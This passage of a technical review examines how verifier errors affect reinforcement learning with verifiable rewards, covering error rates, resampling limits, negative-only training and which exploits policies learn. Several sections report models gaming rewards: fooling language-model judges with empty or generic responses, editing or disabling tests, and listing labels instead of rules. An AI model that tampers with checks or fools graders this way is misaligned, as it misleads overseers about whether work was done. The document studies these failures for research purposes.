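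In small groups, false positives mainly add noise. In the same example, about 31% of groups contain only wrong responses, at least one of which the verifier accepts. Only 8% of groups contain a correct response. Training on these all-wrong groups shifts probability from some wrong answers to others. Over many groups, the shifts cancel out if the verifier's errors are random on each check, but not if it keeps accepting the same wrong answers.

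### Training runs with unequal error rates

In the code generation runs by Rad and colleagues at a J of 0.3, accuracy ended at 16.0% with an FNR of 70% and no false positives, and at 14.6% with an FPR of 70% and no false negatives. They say this supports their finding that the last mistakes disappear faster when the FNR is zero, but accuracy here was lower with an FNR of zero. The finding also applies to policies that are almost always right, while the policies in these runs solved fewer than one problem in six.

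The speed law explains the order better. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, it gives 52% of the clean speed with the false negatives and 23% with the false positives. For groups of eight, which these runs used, it gives 33% and 27%. The actual gains were 40% and 23% of the clean gain. The comparison is rough, because the problems varied in difficulty and the results from the two noisy verifiers differ by about eight of the 594 held-out problems.

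In the arithmetic runs by Egashira and colleagues, a random FNR of 50% harmed OLMo more than a random FPR of 50% did, but it harmed Qwen slightly less.

Plesner and colleagues originally advised developers to favor precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, even if the verifier then rejects more correct responses. They based this advice on the two language model judges described earlier, because the policy trained with the less precise judge did much worse. They reasoned that a policy exploits bad solutions that pass, whereas a wrong rejection makes it try other solutions, and a programming problem usually has many.

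In their September 2026 revision, they say these results don't establish that false positives are more harmful than false negatives. Each judge graded a different policy, and precision depends on how often the policy is right. For example, a judge that accepts 95% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones has a precision of 95% when 80% of the results are correct, but 83% when half are. Low precision can therefore result from poor training as well as cause it.

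The revision also includes a test of 25 combinations of FPR and FNR, each between 5% and 50%. For every group of rollouts, the software made two independent random decisions. With a probability equal to the FNR, it turned every passed test into a failure, and with a probability equal to the FPR, it turned every failed test into a pass. If it made neither change, the advantages were clean, and if it made both, they were reversed. If it made only one, all responses had the same reward and every advantage was zero. The probabilities are

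- clean: (1 − FPR)(1 − FNR)
- reversed: FPR · FNR
- zero: FPR + FNR − 2 · FPR · FNR

Swapping the false positive and false negative rates leaves all three unchanged, so Plesner and colleagues conclude that this test can't show which error is worse. A penalty for missing code remained, but they calculate that it barely affects this symmetry.

In six of the ten pairs with swapped rates, the run with more false negatives scored higher, by up to 2.4 points. Since the rates had the same effect in both orders, these differences must come almost entirely from chance variation between single runs, but a reader who didn't know this could easily mistake them for a real effect. The design also rules out accepting one wrong response while rejecting another in the same group, which is how a false positive harms training on a hard prompt.

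The access-control experiments of Arunkumar and colleagues give better evidence for an asymmetry: verifiers that scored too high did more harm than verifiers that scored too low. But the verifiers' errors depended on features of the explanations, so exploitation, and not just the direction of the errors, may explain the result.

### The cost of rejecting right answers

False negatives can still harm training when there are many of them. In their TinyV study, Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of a rule-based checker's rejections were wrong, and they measured how such rejections affect training on hard mathematics problems. Early in training, the checker rejected all eight responses on 50% of prompts, while language model graders rejected all eight on only 35%. On the 15% of prompts that make up the difference, the policy had produced a right answer but received no signal from it. The gap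 narrowed later in training.

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that regrades only the answers the checker rejects. It adds about 6% to the cost of training. The table compares models trained with the checker alone to models trained with both the checker and TinyV.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, checker alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
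|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's improvement comes from HardVerify-Math, 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. The model's average on the other three benchmarks rose by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The training questions were also ones where the checker had wrongly rejected answers, so the gain would probably be smaller with a typical dataset. However, a rule-based checker graded the other three benchmarks and may have missed some of the improvement there.

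TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it lowers the false negative rate but may raise the false positive rate. Plesner and colleagues point out that the TinyV study didn't examine this risk.

A trainer could instead avoid questions whose answers are hard to check. Xu and colleagues tried this by training on 5,000 questions from another dataset, most with simple numerical answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, lower than after training on the hard-to-check questions with the faulty checker. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the result suggests that leaving out such questions can reduce accuracy more than tolerating the wrong rejections.

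False negatives do permanent damage when the verifier rejects every correct response on a whole subject. Suppose half of the responses are correct and the verifier rejects 95% of those. About 18% of groups of eight still contain an accepted response, and every accepted response is correct, so the policy can learn slowly. If the verifier rejects every correct response, no group provides a training signal and longer training doesn't help. Longer training did help in the planted rejection runs by Egashira and colleagues, where a few correct answers got through.

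### Sampling until an answer passes

The two errors also do different amounts of harm when the model isn't being trained. In resampling, a system draws answers from a fixed model until the verifier accepts one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that false negatives are a minor problem here because the system can keep drawing until a correct answer passes. But drawing more answers doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right, so false positives limit accuracy regardless of computing power.

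*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a system that draws N answers and submits one of the accepted ones at random. Let a be the probability that an answer is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted. On a single problem, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance of success rises toward a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The table shows this chance for a model that is right 10% of the time.

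| Answers drawn | Perfect verifier | FNR of 50% | FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 55% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 69% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 69% |

The verifier with the false negatives has a J of 0.5, compared with 0.95 for the other, but it gives better results with 22 or more answers. The ceiling depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates, (1 − FNR)/FPR, while J is their difference. If a stricter verifier halves both acceptance rates, the ceiling stays the same but the system needs twice as many attempts. If it cuts the FPR by a larger proportion than it cuts the acceptance of right answers, the ceiling rises. According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), Dorner and colleagues (2025) study how the relationship between these two rates governs the trade-off between accuracy and compute.

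Stroebl and colleagues estimated these ceilings for programming models, using the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier and the extended tests as the standard of correctness. Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. Some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

They also gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted various penalties for wrong ones that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computing. A problem that takes many attempts is usually a hard one, so the program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the value of a correct one, the best choice for a weak model could be to make no attempts.

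The same ceiling applies to training only if the verifier's errors persist. Dymetman showed that under a very weak KL penalty, the best policy approaches the starting model restricted to accepted responses. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same response, this restricted model's accuracy on a prompt is exactly a/s. If the errors are redrawn each time the verifier grades a response, a wrong answer that passes once will usually fail the next time the policy produces it. Training can average over these repeated verdicts, unlike a system that grades each answer only once.

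### Learning only from rejections

If a verifier's rejections are reliable and its acceptances aren't, a trainer can avoid rewarding the acceptances. This is the idea behind Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), the method that Xu, He and colleagues propose. It makes rejected responses less probable without directly making any response more probable. The strength of the push against a rejected response is proportional to

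2/(1 + e^(−βΔ))

Δ is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under a reference model, and β is a positive constant (not the KL coefficient). The push has strength 1 when the two probabilities are equal and weakens as the response becomes less likely than under the reference model. Without this limit, the policy might keep moving away from old mistakes and start making new ones.

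NOPO also multiplies the push by the share of the group that the verifier accepts, so accepted responses still affect training, but only through their number. If the verifier accepts none, the group has no effect, because nothing indicates where the probability should go instead. In a group of eight wrong responses with one accepted, NOPO pushes the seven rejected ones down at an eighth of full strength and leaves the accepted one alone, whereas GRPO would give the accepted one an advantage of +2.65. A mistake that the verifier always accepts can still become more common under NOPO, because it never gets pushed down and the probability taken from rejected responses has to go to other responses.

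Xu, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on programming, logic and mathematics problems with partial verifiers. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B solved 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts when trained with NOPO and 48.9% when trained with GRPO. Qwen3-8B solved 52.1% with NOPO and 48.3% with GRPO. For Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, the comparison between the two methods depends heavily on the number of attempts.

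| Attempts | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO was far better on the first attempt, even though it rewarded wrong programs that passed the public tests. NOPO barely improved the first attempt but solved many more problems when given 512 attempts. To benefit from those attempts, a user would need a way to pick out the correct program, and some wrong programs would again pass the public tests.

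Avoiding false positives may be only part of the reason for the gain over many attempts. Earlier work cited by Xu, He and colleagues found that penalizing wrong answers also keeps a policy's responses more varied, which helps over many attempts. A simpler method that gives accepted responses a small positive weight reached 63.6% in 512 attempts, so most of the gain was possible without ignoring accepted responses completely.

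NOPO also needs a verifier that catches enough mistakes. On Olympiad mathematics, a language model that searched for errors flagged only about a tenth of the wrong answers, and GRPO did slightly better than NOPO with the larger model. The verifier's rejections must also be reliable. A correct program has to pass valid public tests, so a failure is good evidence of a mistake. But more than a third of the answers rejected by the checker in the TinyV study were correct, and NOPO would have made those answers less probable. The audit by Huang and colleagues showed that rule-based checkers like this one are usually more reliable when they accept an answer than when they reject one.

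## What determines which exploit a policy learns

Policies don't exploit most of a verifier's weaknesses. In the planted-phrase runs by Egashira and colleagues, the policy learned to use some phrases and dropped others that earned the same reward. In Zhang's study, thousands of programs passed weak tests and earned reward but failed stricter tests, yet such programs never came to dominate the policy's output. Three properties help explain which exploits a policy learns. An exploit is discoverable if the policy sometimes produces it before training has rewarded it. It is input-independent if it works on every prompt. The third property is how much the policy loses by using it, whether through fewer correct answers, lower rewards from other sources or a larger KL penalty.

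### How often a policy meets an exploit

Suppose a run has 500 steps, with 250 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. That makes a million rollouts. If the dataset has 5,000 prompts, each gets 200 of them. The table shows how many times the verifier would reward an exploit if the policy's behavior didn't change.

| How often the policy produces it | Works on every prompt | Works on one prompt |
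|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 300,000 | 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0002 |

A trigger with a probability of 1 in 10,000 earns a reward about 100 times if it works on every prompt, and each reward reinforces the same habit. If it works on only one prompt, the policy would never be rewarded for it in 98% of runs.

Suppose instead that every prompt has its own gap, which the policy hits once in 10,000 attempts. The run again contains about 100 rewarded exploits, and the verifier's initial FPR is the same as with the universal trigger. But the rewards are spread across about 100 different prompts, and each reinforces a different wrong answer.

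This helps explain why planted words spread while gaps in real test suites did not. The word "python" worked on every sum. A gap in a test suite usually affects only one task, so it can earn regular rewards only if the model already makes the matching mistake often, as in the first row. Zhang found mistakes of this kind. Zhang's experiment had 250 tasks. A million rollouts spread evenly across that many tasks would give each one 4,000. If an exploit worked on only one task and the policy produced it there once in 10,000 rollouts, it would appear only 0.4 times on average.

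### The same wrong answer on every problem

Li and colleagues tested input-independence directly in the multiplication experiments described earlier. The verifier always accepted one particular wrong answer to each of the 64 problems, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64. Before training, wrong answers made up about 12.8% of accepted responses, averaged over the problems. The table shows the change in this share, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

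| Training method | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All problems share one |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients with Adam | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| The same, with a learning rate three times as high | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | −10.3 | +66.3 |

In the first row, the average increase is small, but the final share ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs. In the other two rows, the shared wrong answer clearly took over. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference, so the effect comes from the parameters that the problems have in common.

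A short calculation shows why. If q is the average reward, an accepted response has an advantage of 1 − q before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and a rejected one has −q. Suppose the verifier accepts a certain wrong answer in a share u of the cases where the policy gives it. The average advantage of that answer is

u(1 − q) − (1 − u)q = u − q

The wrong answer becomes more common while u, the fraction of its uses that the verifier rewards, is larger than q, the fraction of all the policy's responses that earn reward. Suppose the policy gives this answer equally often on all 64 problems. If the verifier accepts it on only one problem, u is 1.6%, and training will suppress it in any policy that earns reward on more than 1.6% of its responses. If the verifier accepts it on half the problems, it can spread until the policy earns reward on half of its responses, and then it declines.

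The calculation assumes that the average reward is the same on every problem and that the effect of training on one problem carries over fully to the others. Li and colleagues derive a more general version that weights each problem by how strongly it affects the others, but they caution that other effects in their model are about as large. Even wrong answers that the verifier accepted on only one problem became more common at the highest learning rates they tried.

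The value of u also depends on which tasks the policy makes the mistake on. A policy seldom writes one task's wrong program in response to another task, where the tests would reject it, so other tasks do little to raise or lower that program's probability. That may be why the false positives in Zhang's runs held steady, while the problem-specific wrong answers here disappeared. Li and colleagues explain the disagreement between studies similarly, but nobody has measured u for those larger models.

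In a final experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to different accuracy. The starting model had learned one wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem and another that was specific to each problem. One repair made the verifier reject the shared answer, and the other made it reject all the specific ones. Accuracy ended at 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. Verifier reward ended above 97% in every case, so it did not reveal the lower accuracy.

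### Opening phrases and empty responses

A language model used as a judge can have blind spots unrelated to the question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered one when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence from the starting model surged. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the outputs became a generic phrase that announced reasoning but contained none.

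Zhao and colleagues then submitted that phrase as the complete answer to questions from several datasets. Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 67% of the time on one set of general questions and 68% on another, while GPT-4o accepted it 29% and 21% of the time. If u is 67%, the phrase can spread until the policy earns reward on about two-thirds of its responses. With GPT-4o as the judge, the phrase would stop spreading at a much lower level of skill.

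That collapse occurred in a single run. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, ten times against a judge based on Qwen3-30B, using 500 problems from the MATH dataset. Each run had 8,000 rollouts. Five of the ten runs collapsed, which the study defines as producing at least 200 false positives. On GSM8K, three of ten runs collapsed. Across all 20 runs, 88% of the 13,190 false positives were empty responses.

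In runs this short, whether a policy finds an exploit depends a lot on chance. A trigger with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only a 55% chance of appearing in 8,000 rollouts, so two runs with identical settings could easily differ in whether the policy finds it. The number of false positives was also very uneven across the MATH runs. The mean was 655, but Gupta and Joshi report a median of 168.

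Li, Wu and Liu also searched for short strings that make a judge accept a wrong response, but the results poorly predicted what happened in training.

| Judge | Share of MATH questions on which at least one string worked | Result of training with the small policy |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 99% | No collapse |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 runs collapsed |
| General-Verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 runs collapsed |

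Omni-Judge was mainly vulnerable to text that imitates the formatting of a chat message, and the policy never discovered this. General-Verifier resisted strings found by attacking other models, but when a solution was cut off before the answer, it made up an answer and approved the solution. A policy with a length limit can produce unfinished solutions just by reaching the limit, so this weakness was much easier to find.

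The size of the policy also mattered. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and Qwen3-30B as the judge, three runs had 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold for collapse. The larger policy solved more problems, so it would have lost more correct answers by giving empty responses.

### Shortcuts that look different on every problem

An exploit can be input-independent even if its text changes from one problem to the next. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a task that describes several trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier only checks whether the response gives the correct label for each train shown. A response that lists the labels therefore passes, and the same method works on every problem.

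Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model against this verifier for about 500 steps. They also scored its responses with a stricter check, which renames the trains before applying the rule, so that a real rule still works but a list of names fails. The training reward and the stricter score rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the stricter score leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In a second run that used the stricter check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

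Tests of finished models suggest that models take the shortcut most often when the real task is hard. Across the models tested, 458 of 498 shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the difficulty levels. GPT-5 used the shortcut on 4 of 1,000 problems, while GPT-5 nano, which solved far fewer problems, used it on 368. GPT-5 mini used it on none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

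But difficulty alone doesn't lead a model to use the shortcut. A finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model solved almost none of the harder problems and never used it. The 32-billion-parameter version didn't use it either, but its successor, Olmo 3.1, had more reinforcement learning and used it 13 times. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the two training runs, because the models differ in other ways and OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models.

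Rubric-based training allows an even looser kind of shortcut. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain, and a judge decides which items the response satisfies. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they took the rubric items that the training judge had just begun to credit and counted how many a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

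| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Repeating the medical run with the weak judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave the same pattern, so a larger policy didn't solve the problem.

The rubric items differed from question to question, but the judges' mistakes were of three main types. They credited responses that met only part of a requirement, inferred claims that the response never made, or accepted a related topic in place of a specific point. Each type accounted for roughly a third of the 53,447 wrong credits, and the proportions barely changed during training. The policy apparently got better at writing answers that led to these mistakes, rather than finding a new kind.

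The percentage covers only newly credited items, so its rise overstates the change if the policy had run out of items it could really satisfy. However, the policy trained with the weak judge also declined on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score kept improving until the end.

### Exploits inherited from training data

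Training before reinforcement learning can make an exploit much easier to discover. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both, so it can earn the reward by solving the problem or by tampering with the files. Only two of eight models learned to tamper when they went straight into reinforcement learning.

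The researchers then trained models on solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, before starting reinforcement learning. They followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test. But o4-mini had occasionally tampered when it couldn't find an answer, so about 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions they kept involved tampering.

The models still almost never tampered right after this training. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached tampering rates of 80% to 90%, although neither had learned to tamper without the examples. Gupta and Joshi count these two among six primed models. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

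Some of that resistance depended on the proportion of examples that involved tampering. Khalifa and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% involved tampering. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models that had resisted at 1.2%, reached a tampering rate of about 80% with each set, though more slowly with the 5% set. That set had only 100 examples of tampering, fewer than the roughly 190 in the original data, so the proportion seems to matter more than the number. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% with the 5% set and at roughly 50% with the other two.

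The examples also seem to influence which exploit the policy learns. In every problem, the policy could either disable the test or change the target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B, which had been given o4-mini's solutions, tampered almost entirely by disabling the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had not been given them, changed the target instead. The two models also differ in size, so the examples may not be the only cause.

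Gupta and Joshi report that filtering the examples by checking them against the true answer, instead of the test that the teacher could edit, removes the inherited tampering.

### What an exploit costs

Wang and colleagues planted eight biases in a judge, and the policy learned to exploit six of them, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started later when the rewarded feature was less common in good answers. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 sped up learning but preserved this pattern.

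Once discovered, an exploit spread faster if the policy could produce it easily. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was a strict layout, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% regardless of the size of the bonus. When asked to produce each feature, the untrained Qwen3-4B succeeded 66% of the time with the layout and at least 95% of the time with the others.

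An exploit that starts late can still be severe. Self-praise was the last feature the policy exploited on both sets of tasks, and it did the most damage. On a health benchmark, the policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without any bias. The policy that began adding blessing phrases earlier, at step 68, scored 43.2.

A second reward can discourage an exploit. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the number puzzle from Khalifa and colleagues with human-style demonstrations, 10% of which involved tampering. It reports that a policy trained with ordinary RLVR soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. When a learned reward for resembling the demonstrations was added, the policy tampered very little, and its accuracy was close to that of a policy trained with the true reward. Most of the demonstrations were honest, so a policy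 that always tampered would have lost some of the second reward. A stronger KL penalty also kept the policy closer to human responses, but it limited the gain in reward.

How much reward a policy gives up by using an exploit also depends on how much it could get by solving the task. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems and let them edit the function that ran the tests. Both models tried to edit the tests from the first steps, but most attempts failed because the new tests still contained checks that the model's own program couldn't pass. After about ten steps, the models went back to trying to solve the problems. From about step 25, they returned to editing the tests, now replacing them with ones that checked nothing. This happened with all five random seeds for both models.

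A policy can try an exploit often without finding a version that works. Training discouraged the failed attempts, but the honest attempts that replaced them rarely earned the main reward either. When a working version of the exploit appeared, few other responses were earning that reward. Gupta and Joshi report that by the end of training, Phi-4-mini tampered in 99.9% of its responses and could solve only 1.2% of the problems.

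Wu and Tang tested whether the models tampered because they earned too few rewards for honest solutions. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to tampering, but Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and did return to it. They also limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 made both models tamper successfully sooner.

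The formula u − q partly explains this. A working edit is always accepted, so u is 1 and the edit's average advantage is 1 − q. This advantage is close to 1 when the policy solves almost nothing and shrinks as the policy improves, but it stays positive until the policy solves every problem. Earning more reward from honest solutions should therefore slow the learning of the exploit without removing the incentive. Phi-4-mini may have avoided the exploit because it stopped trying to edit the tests before it found an edit that worked.

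### Exploits in developers' own training runs

Reports from model developers show how common such opportunities are in large collections of training tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a run in which the developers made 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments they had already audited. Some environments exposed the correct solution in the project's version history or revealed the names of hidden tests. Others had missing instructions or files, so not all 305 fixes addressed exploits.

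Each leaked solution is specific to its task, but a policy that learns to search the version history for solutions can use that method on every task in an environment with the same leak. Counting each leaked answer as a separate error would hide that one method can exploit them all.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another model for software tasks, describes how its developers tried to keep the policy from discovering exploits. After seeing a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments, they built examples from those cases and added them to the training that precedes reinforcement learning. They also had a separate agent search each environment for exploits. The agent found many that the policy had not used during training, and the developers repeated the search after each round of repairs until it found no more.

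The agent's results are consistent with the experiments on judges, in which a deliberate search and a policy in training found different weaknesses. A stronger policy may find an exploit that the current policy has never used. Neither report gives the share of rollouts that used an exploit or compares training with and without the repairs. The reports therefore show that opportunities for exploitation exist in practice, but not how much harm they would have done without the repairs.

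## Does random error cost accuracy that longer training cannot recover?

Under Rad and colleagues' law, training with any verifier that has a positive J eventually produces as good a policy as training with a perfect verifier. They conclude that developers can make up for a noisy reward with more compute. If so, a developer could pay for either a better verifier or a longer run.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K with GRPO. The study injected false positives and false negatives at controlled rates and varied the number of rollouts per prompt. Runs with these errors had lower validation accuracy than clean runs even with many more rollouts, and each increase in rollouts helped much less than the one before. The study concludes that more compute can't substitute for verifier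 quality.

Adding rollouts, however, differs from adding training steps. If the verifier accepts half of the responses, the GRPO formula implies that going from 8 to 64 rollouts per prompt strengthens the average push toward correct answers by only about 7%, because a group of eight already estimates the mean and standard deviation fairly well. A verifier with a J of 0.5 halves that push at any group size. Extra rollouts help more on prompts where few responses pass, strengthening the push about 2.6-fold when 1% do, but they also help clean training. The law itself therefore implies that the gap should persist if only the number of rollouts grows. The result is evidence against the claim that any kind of computing can compensate for noise, but much weaker evidence against the claim that longer training can.

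False negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives in this study. Under the speed law, false negatives are also worse than false positives once a policy solves more than half of its prompts, which small models can do on GSM8K.

### Losses after ten epochs

El Mansouri and colleagues report much larger losses from random errors than most other studies do. The table shows how many percentage points their uncorrected Dr. GRPO runs finished below the clean run for the same model. The two smallest models trained on GSM8K and the other three on MATH, a set of competition problems.

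| J | FPR and FNR | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% and 15% | 3.2 | 5.6 | – | – | – |
| 0.7 | 10% and 20% | 4.9 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 20% and 30% | 8.4 | 12.7 | – | – | – |
| 0.3 | 30% and 40% | 12.1 | 15.5 | 14.7 | 0.2 | 27.4 |
| 0.1 | 40% and 50% | 26.0 | 30.7 | – | – | – |

The losses range from 0.2 to 30.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B lost less with the noisier verifier, probably by chance. Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points at a J of 0.3, but Qwen3-8B lost only about two points at a J of 0.4 in Plesner and colleagues' work.

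Gupta and Joshi suggest that the training setup explains part of this difference. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed ten epochs with five rollouts per prompt and a KL penalty. They also removed clipping, GRPO's usual limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. They later tested the effect of clipping on Llama-3.2-1B, but in runs of 50 steps, compared with roughly 1,170 steps in the full runs.

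| J | 50 steps, no clipping | 50 steps, standard clipping | Ten epochs, no clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 51.3% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 53.8% | 53.0% |
| 0.3 | 41.8% | 48.5% | 50.2% |

Clipping raised accuracy by about six points. Fifty steps with clipping did almost as well as ten epochs without it, and slightly better at a J of 0.5. The lack of clipping therefore explains some of the low scores.

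The accuracy gap between noise levels persisted with clipping and with longer training. The run at a J of 0.3 finished 9.5 points below the run at 0.7 after 50 steps without clipping, 8.4 points below with clipping, and 9.7 points below after ten epochs. If noise had only delayed learning, the gap should eventually have shrunk. However, each comparison is between single runs, and the 50-step test included no clean run, so we can't tell whether clipping would also have raised the clean score.

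### Where a KL penalty stops the policy

With a KL penalty, even unlimited training doesn't fully remove the effect of random errors. The reward pushes the policy toward correct answers with a strength proportional to J, while the penalty pulls it back toward the starting model, more strongly the further it moves. Training settles where the two balance, so a lower J leaves the policy closer to the starting model.

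The balance follows from the rule given earlier, that the best policy under a penalty multiplies the starting share of each kind of response by exp(a/β), where a is its acceptance rate. Correct and wrong responses differ in acceptance rate by J, so

odds of a correct answer = starting odds · e^(J/β)

The table applies this to a policy that starts at 20% accuracy.

| J | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
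|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 97% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 83% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 40% | 26% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary GRPO, where the exponent is J/β divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. But they used a β of 0.01, so even when J is only 0.1, an exponent of J/β alone predicts a loss too small to measure. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is at most ½, makes the predicted loss even smaller.

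Rad and colleagues' equation gives a larger effect. In it, the reward's effect on the policy shrinks faster than the penalty's as mistakes become rare. If β is a hundredth of the learning rate, a policy that starts at 20% accuracy settles at about 99.5% with a perfect verifier and 93% with an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 40%. This loss of 6.5 points is still smaller than the losses El Mansouri and colleagues measured at the same J of 0.3 in four of five models, though larger than the loss in Llama-3.2-3B.

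A KL penalty therefore makes some of the loss permanent in principle, but it probably explains only a small part of these results. Noise in the updates, which longer training doesn't remove at a fixed learning rate, may explain more. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped each verdict separately in groups of only five, and Plesner and colleagues found that flipping verdicts separately did more harm than flipping whole groups.

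### Answer keys made from a model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang argue that earlier studies made RLVR look more robust than it is. They sampled 20 answer keys from a widely cited "incorrect" set, built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers that had been marked wrong, and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form.

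To clean the set, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then compared the keys with these lists using a symbolic checker and a language model judge. They removed 16.4% of the keys, which left 12,769 problems. A final manual check of 100 judgments found no errors.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answer keys. On problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME and AMC, it scored 10.0 and 8.5 points lower. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When given several attempts per problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

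These errors are systematic, and an incorrect key can make J negative on its problem. If 40% of the policy's wrong answers match the key, J is −0.4. Longer training only reinforces the mistake. Zhu and Kang stopped after three epochs because they saw no further improvement. The average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys because the model already tended to give the rewarded answers.

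The result doesn't refute the experiments with random flips, in which a correct answer still earned more on average than a wrong one. Zhu and Kang dispute the practical relevance of Lv and colleagues' work, arguing that random flips are a poor model of deterministic verifiers.

Accuracy fell even further when Zhu and Kang replaced the keys with random integers between 1 and 1,000, ending 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. The law predicts little change here, because a policy seldom matches such a key and J is therefore close to zero. GRPO's scaling may explain the decline. When only one of 16 rollouts matches, it gets an advantage of +3.87, which strongly reinforces a lucky guess.

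Changing the algorithm didn't help much. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to ordinary GRPO on data with wrong answer keys for half of the problems, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction with the true error rates. None gained more than two points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data.

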